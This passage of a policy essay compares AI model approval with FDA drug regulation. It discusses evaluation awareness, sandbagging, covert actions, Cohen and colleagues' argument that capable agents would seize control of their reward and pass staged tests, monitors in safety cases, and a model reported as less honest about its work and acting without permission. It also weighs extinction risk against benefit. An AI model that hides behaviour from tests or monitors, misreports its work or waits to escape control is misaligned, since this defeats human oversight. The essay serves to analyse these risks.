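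If flight software causes one crash in every ten million hours across a fleet, crashes accumulate and investigators learn from them. For an event that can happen only once, the rule of three sets no limit, because n has to count occasions on which the event could have occurred. Suppose a developer records three million conversations in which a model makes no attempt to escape human control. The record would exclude a rate above 1 in a million if every conversation had offered a real chance to escape, but a model answering questions about recipes has no such chance. If the regulator wants to know what the model will do on the first day it could succeed, n is zero and 3/n sets no limit. The developer has also, in effect, tested one patient three million times, because every conversation involves the same model and any hidden fault would be present in all of them.

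### A trial with 153 beginners

Trials work for AI when the question is what a model does for the people who use it. For example, biologists worry that a chatbot could help a beginner make a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Their 153 participants were from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, and had little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

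The participants worked alone in a real laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks together imitated the process of making a virus from its genetic code, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Nobody told them which materials to use or how to proceed. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample had come from.

Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the trial by how many people completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, though chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6 per cent of the time. The AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps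 the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

A drug reviewer would find the design familiar but would also see its main weakness, which is low statistical power. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is too wide to establish whether the models gave dangerous help, so the application would fail under approval regulation, where the developer bears the burden of proof.

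The result also became outdated much faster than a drug trial's would. Participants began in June 2025 with models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Opus 4, and got access to GPT-5 only about two weeks before the end. The paper came out the following February, and by September 2026 OpenAI's newest release was GPT-6 Astra. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate. A regulator could demand a new trial for each important model, but eight weeks in the laboratory, plus recruitment and analysis, is a long time in this industry. Still, a developer willing to pay and wait can answer the question. It has no comparable trial for loss of control, because the test subject would be the model instead of human volunteers, and the model may not behave typically during the trial.

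### Harms that nobody has listed

Hong and colleagues knew what harm to measure. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight described a harder situation, now called Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but have no well-founded probabilities for them. Carpenter and Ezell think this may well apply to AI, and that regulators also face what John Kay and Mervyn King call "radical uncertainty", in which people cannot even list all the possible outcomes.

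They give the example of banking, where officials ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis to estimate how an institution would cope with a bad year, but none of the scenarios included a severe enough fall in house prices. Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model misbehave, has the same weakness, because testers can only try what occurs to them. A more capable model may find routes to harm that they would not think of.

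*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers critics who conclude that existential harm is too speculative to regulate by citing the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in 1986. Engineers had warned against the launch without large statistical trials to support them. The essay argues that risk managers routinely have to use imprecise and contested expert judgements, and that they have nothing better when doing nothing is itself a choice. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands an exact probability before acting. But the Challenger engineers had more evidence than AI regulators do, because they had seen damaged seals from earlier flights.

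Carpenter and Ezell also warn that being able to imagine the end of the world does not justify the strictest possible rule, and that an assessor should consider how people would respond as the danger developed. That advice suits harms that build up over months, such as a wave of fraud, but it helps much less with a harm that would remove people's ability to respond.

### Models that recognise a test

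Unlike a patient's liver, an AI model may behave differently in a trial than outside it, because it may be able to recognise that it is being tested. This ability is called evaluation awareness. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as breaking a rule and hiding it from the user. In their tests, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also wrote more often, in their step-by-step reasoning, that the situation looked like a test. When the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, the models acted covertly more often. So at least part of the improvement may have come from better recognition of tests.

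Later system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe the same difficulty. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 13 per cent of the conversations in one set of automated checks. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition, the model misbehaved more in some tests. In 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo early access to Claude Opus 4.6, but the model recognised tests so often that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment. Apollo did not think the results would be strong evidence of the model's real tendencies without much more work.

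OpenAI has since suggested that developers track this ability and set thresholds that block a training run, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That would be useful as long as a model's written reasoning shows when it suspects a test. Someone who relied only on that reasoning would miss a model that recognised the test without mentioning it.

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Science, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell consider an extreme form of the problem. They write about long-term planning agents, AI systems that choose actions according to how well they expect them to serve a goal over a long period. Suppose developers train such an agent to maximise a reward, a number they raise when they like its work. The agent can earn reward by working well, but it could get more, and more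 reliably, by taking control of the reward and stopping people from taking it back. Cohen and colleagues expect a capable enough agent to do this if it expects to succeed.

A tester could give an AI agent a real opportunity to escape human control, but if the agent took it, the test would cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent. The tester could instead stage a false opportunity, but a capable agent would recognise it and behave as well as a harmless agent would, so the tester could not tell whether the agent was safe. Cohen and colleagues conclude that tests of such agents are either dangerous or uninformative, and they want governments to prohibit developers from building them.

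The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but each premise is open to doubt. Today's models may not pursue reward over long periods. They first learn to predict text, and later training may have left them with a mixture of habits and no single goal. The Hugging Face agents' curiosity about how their test was scored looks like the interest in reward that Cohen and colleagues predict, but the agents made no attempt at lasting control. The argument doesn't require every agent to pursue long-term reward, though, because a regulator who cannot tell which agents do faces the same difficulty with all of them.

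The claim about recognising tests is stronger, since even very simple programs have done it. The computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to remove fast-breeding "digital organisms", small self-copying programs, by checking each new mutant in a separate test environment. The organisms evolved to recognise that environment and stop copying themselves while they were in it. This doesn't show that an agent could recognise every test. If it could never tell a staged opportunity from a real one, it would have to act the same way in both, and its conduct in the test would predict its conduct outside. But testers would have to keep up the deception every time, while a patient agent would lose little by behaving well until it had evidence that is very hard to fake, such as months of dealings with millions of real customers.

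The weakest point may be the phrase "sufficiently capable", because nobody knows where that level lies. Tests can work on systems below it. The July break-in did real damage, but OpenAI also learned a great deal about its agents from it. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests, as the blogger thezvi recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. An agent of the kind Cohen and colleagues describe would not have failed the tests so openly.

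If they are right, such failures will disappear once models become capable enough, and developers may mistake this for success. A failed test would still be a good reason to refuse a model, but a pass would prove less with each generation, which is a problem for approval regulation because it depends on passes.

### Looking for something other than good behaviour

A developer can avoid this dilemma by showing that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, whatever it might try to do. Companies' safety policies mostly start this way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes twelve policies that set out how developers will test their models for severe risks and reduce the risks they find. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches a "High" level of a dangerous capability until the company has reduced the risk enough. At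 the "Critical" level, the company must also have safeguards in place during development.

Evidence that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe is good evidence while models are weak. It becomes unreliable if a model can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and unavailable once a model is strong. In August 2026 OpenAI had early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, adds that several models together could cause a catastrophe that tests of one model would miss. She also finds that companies give little justification for their numerical thresholds.

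In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed industry-wide limits that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI would set these thresholds partly by "perplexity", a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist concedes the scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculates its own scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, and a regulator could hardly base a decision on a measurement that only the applicant can make.

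Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out how it reaches its answers. If they could read a model's aims this way, it would matter much less whether the model recognised tests. Carpenter and Ezell note that these researchers have often worked on small models, and that it is still unclear how much their methods reveal about large ones. Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 was useful because the researchers knew which signal they wanted to suppress. To certify a model, researchers would have to show that it contains no dangerous aims, including kinds they had not thought of.

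The reasoning that a model writes down as it works is easier to read. OpenAI advises developers to hide this reasoning from the automated graders that decide rewards, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to conceal what it is doing. The reasoning is already becoming less dependable as evidence. OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so it wants the first of its proposed thresholds to focus on monitoring.

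Staged release is the closest substitute for the phases of a drug trial. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in a sealed environment, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. Going slowly proved useful in July, when OpenAI gave some employees a model built for long tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and then restored limited use.

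Staging works for harms that show up on a small scale first. A drug that would injure thousands of people will usually injure a few during its trials, and careless AI agents give similar warnings. An agent waiting for a good opportunity would give no warning, because the early stages would not offer one. Each successful stage would increase both the developer's confidence and the agent's access.

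### Putting the evidence into a safety case

None of these kinds of evidence is enough alone, so many researchers want developers to combine them in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. British law requires one for every offshore oil platform, a rule introduced after the 1988 Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people.

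A safety case starts from a claim and divides it into smaller claims until each has evidence behind it. A developer might claim that its engineers can use a certain model without risk of catastrophe. It could argue that other software checks everything the model does, that these monitors catch any attempt at sabotage, and that staff can stop the model in time. To test the monitors, a red team could instruct the model to attempt sabotage and count how many attempts the monitors miss. If they catch all 300 out of 300 attempts, the rule of three suggests that they probably miss fewer than 1 in 100. That figure holds only if the red team's attempts are as hard to catch as those the model would make on its own.

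In 2024 Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for an imagined AI model. Its developers could not rule out that it was able to cause a catastrophe, was underperforming on purpose, or was undermining its monitors. The sketches outlined three hypothetical arguments for its safety, based on the model's internals, on controls that would hold even if the model were hostile, and on the incentives in its training.

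On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of capability. In November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

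OpenAI's September guidelines apply only to this stage of training, not to the use of a model inside or outside the company. They call for stronger sandboxes, records that agents cannot alter, and live monitoring that can pause a run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers would review each case and that any of them could stop the run. The company would also hold the managers in charge of a run accountable for its safety in their performance reviews. This process resembles approval regulation on a small scale, except that everyone who can veto a run works for the applicant. thezvi doubted that the plan would be enough, but considered it far better than current practice.

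A safety case can also give false comfort. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board, although engineers had recently completed a safety case for the Nimrod. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. Its writers had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades.

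### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for such mistakes. Suppose that a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That is the chance if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may not be. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

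The vertical bar means "given". The report provides only P(X | A), which is one in a billion. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million. The real risk is therefore about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

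A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do. Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 or 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on it. In 1954 American physicists expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield between 4 and 8 megatons. It yielded 15 because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

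The closest comparison to an AI safety case comes from particle colliders. Before an American collider started work in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strange matter", which could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument as a whole would have a 0.3 per cent chance of being flawed. It did have a flaw, which the experts who approved the collider missed. The argument relied partly on the Earth and stars having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed this out when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was lower still, below one in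 a trillion per year, so the mistake had not made the collider dangerous.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist made an even bolder claim about a later collider, putting the chance that it would produce a disastrous black hole below 10^-40. The chance of an error somewhere in the reasoning behind that figure must have been vastly greater.

For ordinary risks, a flawed argument could just as easily have overstated the risk as understated it, but an estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Ord and colleagues answer the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They reply that nobody knows of any way in which it could, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end in disaster. They also apply the method to their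 own paper, and conclude that even if there were a 90 per cent chance that they were wrong, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

For AI, the numbers would probably be worse, because the science behind a safety case is much younger than physics. Suppose a developer estimates in its safety case that the chance of catastrophe is one in a million. The regulator thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the case is seriously flawed, and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe if it is. These invented figures give a total risk of about 1 in 2,000. Even if more tests of the same kind brought the developer's estimate down to one in a billion, the total would still be about 1 in 2,000.

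Much of the dispute over existential risk is about the 1 per cent in that example. A critic who thinks AI catastrophe far-fetched might replace it with one in a million, and the possible flaw would then add almost nothing to the developer's estimate. No test can supply this number, because it describes what would happen if the tests were misleading. Two regulators could therefore agree about every experiment in the file and still disagree about the model's risk.

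Both could at least agree to ask for a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Ord and colleagues praise a safety report on the later collider for arguing first that black holes would evaporate, and then that they would be harmless even if they did not. In the AI example, a second independent argument with the same 5 per cent chance of a flaw would leave a 1 in 400 chance that both were flawed, and would cut the total risk to roughly 1 in 40,000. But arguments about AI may fail together, like the 27 versions of Knight and Leveson's program. A capability test and a trial of the monitors might both depend on the assumption that the model is not hiding what it can do. If there is a 2 per cent chance that this is false, the total risk is at least 1 in 5,000, and a third argument that depends on the same assumption cannot reduce it below that.

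## How safe is safe enough

Suppose a regulator reads a developer's safety case, allows for the chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and estimates the total risk of catastrophe at 1 in 2,000. Whether that is low enough depends on how much good the model would do if it is safe and how much the world would lose in a catastrophe.

### The break-even probability

Say that a safe product yields a benefit B, a harmful one causes a loss L, and refusing the product yields nothing. If p is the probability that the product is harmful, approval brings B with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p. Its expected value is

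(1 − p)B − pL.

This is above zero when p(B + L) is smaller than B, so the regulator should approve when

p < B/(B + L).

If the loss from a harmful product (L) is nine times the benefit from a safe one (B), the regulator should approve any product with less than a 10 per cent chance of being harmful. If L is a million times B, the limit falls to about one in a million. A model with a 1 in 2,000 chance of being harmful is well under the first limit, but its risk is about 500 times the second.

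A ratio of a million is plausible for human extinction. American economists often value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, the lives of 8 billion people are worth $80 quadrillion. If a model would bring the world $100 billion in benefits, L is 800,000 times B. If it would bring $10 trillion, the ratio drops to 8,000, and the regulator could accept a risk of about 1 in 8,000. Leaving out everyone not yet born makes this estimate of L too low, while applying an American price to the whole world probably makes it too high. Even so, the acceptable risk depends on the size of the benefit as well as the size of the disaster.

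The rule also assumes that refusal is harmless. If a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, refusing this one gives up its benefits and leaves most of the danger in place. The regulator should then count only the risk that approval adds. Developers have a reason to exaggerate how close their rivals are, so a regulator would need its own evidence.

### False approvals and false refusals of drugs

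A regulator can make a false approval, which allows a product that does more harm than good, or a false refusal, which blocks or delays a product that would have done more good than harm. Critics of the FDA have argued for half a century that it makes too many false refusals, drawing mostly on evidence from the years after the 1962 amendments.

In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman counted the drugs with a chemical formula that nobody had sold before. Firms introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To find out whether the 1962 law caused the fall, he used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs depended on market size. Projecting that relationship forward gave about 41 new drugs a year after 1962, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

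Having fewer drugs might have been good for patients if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors fooled by exaggerated claims before 1962 would have prescribed a new drug less once they had seen it fail. He compared demand for new drugs soon after launch with demand four years later and found little difference, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little money on useless drugs. *The Politics of Policy Analysis*, by the political scientist David Seidman, summarises Peltzman's estimates. Patients saved about $100 million a year on ineffective drugs, but lost $300 to $400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and another $50 million because competition weakened. Peltzman estimated that the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug purchases.

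Parts of this calculation are weak. Seidman points out that doctors seldom learn much about a drug from their own patients because they do not run controlled experiments. Steady demand for a drug may therefore show only that doctors never found out it was ineffective. When the FDA reviewed the drugs it had cleared before 1962, it judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Drug research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s, though less sharply than in the United States, so the American law probably explains only part of the American decline. The 1973 paper leaves out drug safety, which Peltzman addressed in a longer study by comparing the losses from an occasional disaster like thalidomide with the losses from delaying important medicines. Seidman calls that comparison highly speculative because nobody knows how many such disasters the law prevented.

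But other evidence points the same way. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs that became available in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971, and found that the United States had fallen well behind, a gap that critics named the "drug lag". According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against approval for AI models, the FDA first approved the heart drug propranolol in 1968, three years after Europeans could get it, and took years more to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay reports expert estimates that delays to this family of drugs caused thousands of deaths a year. More recently, *Peltzman Revisited* found that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits.

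FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) explains why officials might lean towards refusing approval. If the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers can find the victims and blame the agency, but people who die because it held back a good drug never learn that the drug would have saved them. Critics call these deaths an "invisible graveyard".

The criticism so far treats the FDA as too strict in general. Montazerhodjat and Lo asked how strict it should be for each disease in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015). The FDA's usual statistical standard gives a useless drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing its trial. A looser standard would let more useless drugs through but reject fewer good ones. They estimated the harm from each kind of mistake using American data on how much death and disability each disease causes. They counted harm to patients in the trial as well as to later patients,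 and assumed, to be cautious, that every useless drug has side effects. They then calculated which standard would do the least total harm for each disease.

For pancreatic cancer, which kills nearly everyone whose case is advanced, the best standard would let 27.9 per cent of useless drugs pass. The figure was 16.6 per cent for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1 per cent for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, it was only 1.2 per cent, so there the FDA was too lax. The published version of the study, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. One would expect these results from the approval rule, because a dying patient loses little by trying a useless drug and a great deal by missing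 a good one, so L is small compared with B. L is larger for a patient who would probably live for many years anyway.

### When a false approval is final

The same reasoning that favours looser rules for pancreatic cancer drugs favours much stricter ones for existential harm. It also undercuts the most natural argument from the drug lag against an AI regulator. When Peltzman added up the gains and losses from the 1962 law, he could offset bad decisions against good ones. A regulator that approves a hundred drugs and gets three wrong may still do far more good than harm, and it can withdraw the three. If an AI regulator's mistaken approval led to human extinction, the regulator could not reverse the harm or offset it with later approvals.

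Small risks also add up across approvals. If a regulator approves 50 models and each carries an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction, the total risk is about 5 per cent. A drug regulator that accepted the same risk of a lethal product with each approval would expect an occasional scandal and a recall.

A regulator can mostly undo a false refusal, by contrast. If it blocks a safe model this year, it can approve the model next year, and the world then gets nearly all of the later benefits. People who die in the meantime get none of them, so a delay can still do great harm, but the harm has a limit.

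An AI regulator might not share the FDA's bias towards caution. Drug officials fear being blamed when a drug they approved harms identifiable people. Nobody has yet died in an AI takeover, and a real one might leave nobody to assign blame. The companies that lose money from a refusal, however, would be easy to identify and would lobby effectively. An AI regulator might well behave like the FDA when the risk is an ordinary harm, such as bad medical advice from a model, but the pressure could favour approving unsafe systems when the risk is existential.

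### Patients consent, and bystanders do not

A patient who joins a trial has agreed to its risks and may benefit from the drug. Someone with advanced pancreatic cancer can reasonably accept a danger that a healthy person would refuse. After approval, patients and their doctors still decide whether to use the drug.

Nobody can opt out of an existential risk. A farmer who never uses AI would bear the same chance of extinction as the founder of an AI company, who may become extremely rich if all goes well. People would also disagree about how much risk to accept. Jones (2023) notes in *The A.I. Dilemma* that very poor people, who have the most to gain from higher incomes, should be more willing to accept the risk than rich people. Any limit the regulator chose would impose a risk on some people who would have refused it and withhold a benefit from others who would have accepted the risk.

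Governments impose risks without asking each person. People who live under a flight path never agreed to the risk of a crash, and a country that needed consent from all of them could not have airports. Forbidding a technology also affects people who did not agree to the ban, such as a patient whom an AI-designed drug would have cured. Lack of consent alone therefore cannot justify forbidding every risk, but it is a good reason to demand a lower risk than volunteers would accept, and to count benefits to the public rather than profits to the developer.

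### How much risk economists would accept

Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks what chance of extinction would be worth taking if AI made everyone much richer. In one version of his model, society chooses once whether to use advanced AI. If it does, everyone dies at once with probability δ. If they survive, average consumption grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent. He assumes that a year of life is worth six times what the average American consumes in a year, or about $250,000.

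The answer depends heavily on how much extra money adds to people's well-being as they get richer, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit, but when γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling. The table shows the highest extinction risk that Jones finds worth accepting.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
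|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

The case of γ = 2 shows how these figures are calculated. If today's consumption is 1, a person who consumes c has well-being of 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Jones discounts the future by 2 per cent a year, and half of that accounts for the roughly 1 per cent of people who die each year. Total well-being is then 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325, without AI and 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 341.7, with it. The gamble breaks even when (1 − δ) × 341.7 = 325, which makes δ about 4.9 per cent. Even infinite wealth raises the limit only to 7.1 per cent, because people already have six-sevenths of the well-being that money can buy.

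Longer lives make a much greater difference. If AI also cut the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, total well-being with AI would rise to about 458 and the acceptable risk would rise to 29 per cent. A person who might die of cancer or of AI cares about the sum of the two risks, so a large cut in one can offset an increase in the other.

These limits are far looser than one in a million. A 4.9 per cent limit implies that extinction is only about 19 times as bad as successful AI is good. The limits are this loose mainly because B is enormous. It assumes that a single bet, if it succeeded, would make growth five times faster for everybody, forever. One frontier model would deliver only a small part of that. If a hundred successive models shared the 4.9 per cent equally, each could carry a risk of about 1 in 2,000.

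Jones also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, because it also ends everything that later generations might have done. A commenter in a forum discussion, *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, objects that the paper therefore "massively overvalues options that risk extinction". Giving the future more weight in the model addresses this objection only in some cases. Without longer lives, the limit falls from 2.6 to 0.9 per cent when γ is 3 and consumption is infinite, but if AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91 per cent. Lower mortality makes the population grow faster in this version, and because the model barely discounts the future, the extra people add enormous value. Many readers will take this result as a reason to doubt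 how the model adds up lives.

### What a year's delay can buy

Jones leaves safety research out of his calculations, though he suggests that it may be best to postpone AI for as long as waiting lowers the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how fast to adopt a new technology. In their main example, the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 or 3.8 per cent. There is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology will cause a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half the industries using the new technology at that point cannot switch back. The damage in each industry is between one and five times its output with the new technology.

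Each year without a disaster lowers a sensible planner's estimate of the chance of one. In this example, the estimate would fall from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster, and to about 3 per cent after 40. The planner adopts the new technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage and adds the riskier ones later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year.

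If the technology improves by 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster improvement can justify slower adoption. A more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts more of the technology's total value in the distant future, so losing a few early years matters less. The result holds only when the damage would exceed the benefit. If the damage in an industry is small, faster improvement is a reason to adopt sooner. They also find that private firms adopt too quickly, because each firm bears only part of the damage it might cause.

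The planner in this model cares only about average outcomes, so the case for going slowly rests on irreversibility and learning. But the model assumes that the planner learns at the same speed whether one industry or all of them use the technology. If people can learn about a danger only by using the technology, they learn less by waiting. The model also describes a disaster that people survive, and it treats years without a disaster as evidence of safety, although an AI agent waiting for an opportunity to act would produce such years too.

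A regulator can also use the approval rule to decide whether a delay is worthwhile. Suppose L is 1,000 times B, so the limit is about 1 in 1,000, and a model has a 1 in 2,000 chance of causing the harm. The model passes, and approving it today is worth 0.9995B − 0.5B, or about 0.5B. Suppose also that another year of testing and repairs would halve the risk to 1 in 4,000 but lose a twentieth of the benefit. Waiting is then worth 0.95 × 0.99975B − 0.25B, or about 0.7B, so the regulator should wait even though the model already passes.

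With these figures, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by as little as 1 in 20,000. It would be a loss if it did not lower the risk, for example because the developer spent the year repeating tests that a deceptive model could pass. An official who asks for more time should be able to say what the developer will do with it.

### Tiny probabilities, lost lives and invented numbers

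As L grows, the acceptable risk, B/(B + L), approaches zero. Anyone who can imagine a way for a product to end the world could then demand that the regulator refuse it, however weak the evidence. If L is infinite, no benefit is large enough to justify approval. But an infinite L would rule out refusal too, since a blocked model might have helped to stop a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone. The regulator then has to compare how likely extinction is with the model and without it. A vague story about how the model could cause extinction does little to help with that comparison, as with the dropped pencil that Ord and colleagues discuss.

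The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar criticism of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In its strong form, the principle requires governments to prevent an activity until somebody proves it safe. Sunstein argued that this is paralysing because inaction also carries risks, so the principle forbids it too. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) relies on a weaker version. It argues that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of extinction from AI, and that a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse them from acting. This version avoids Sunstein's criticism, but it does not specify how much safety a regulator should demand or how much benefit to give up for it.

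Critics also argue that excessive caution kills people. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* warns that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for one disease, because a general-purpose model might speed up diagnosis, drug discovery and work across the economy. The approval rule can take this serious objection into account. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would prevent a million deaths a year. Delaying it for a year would result in a million deaths, while extinction would kill about 8 billion people, so the delay saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. If the model could prevent half of all the world's deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk by about 1 in 270. Someone who thinks another year of tests would lower the risk by much less than that has a good humanitarian case for releasing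 the model now.

The most damaging objection to the rule is that p, its only measure of danger, is an invented number. Jones calls his values "completely made up" in the version of his model with a yearly extinction risk. When γ is 1 and the yearly risk is 1 per cent, he finds that society should use AI for 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction, but if the yearly risk is 2 per cent, society should not start. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who often criticise exaggerated claims about AI, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can predict car accidents from past accidents, and astronomers can predict an asteroid's path from physics, but forecasters of extinction by AI have no comparable record or theory. *The right way to regulate AI*, a commentary in the Oman Observer, asks more modestly that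 fears of AI rest on "more than speculation" before anyone pauses it.

In a large forecasting tournament in 2022, the typical AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The typical "superforecaster", a person with an excellent record of predicting ordinary events, gave 0.38 per cent. Months of discussion barely narrowed the gap, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that nobody has a reliable method for estimating the risk. Even the lower figure works out at about 1 in 20,000 a year, so the forecasts don't justify treating the risk as zero.

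Even a regulator that declines to estimate p acts as though p is below the limit when it approves a model and above the limit when it refuses. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein defends a rule that does not require an estimate, called maximin, which means picking the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. He would use it only under Knightian uncertainty, when the worst outcome is catastrophic and avoiding it does not require giving up too much. These conditions fit a delay of several months for one unusually powerful model quite well, but they fit a permanent ban on advanced AI less well, because a ban might give up cures for diseases that kill millions of people every year.

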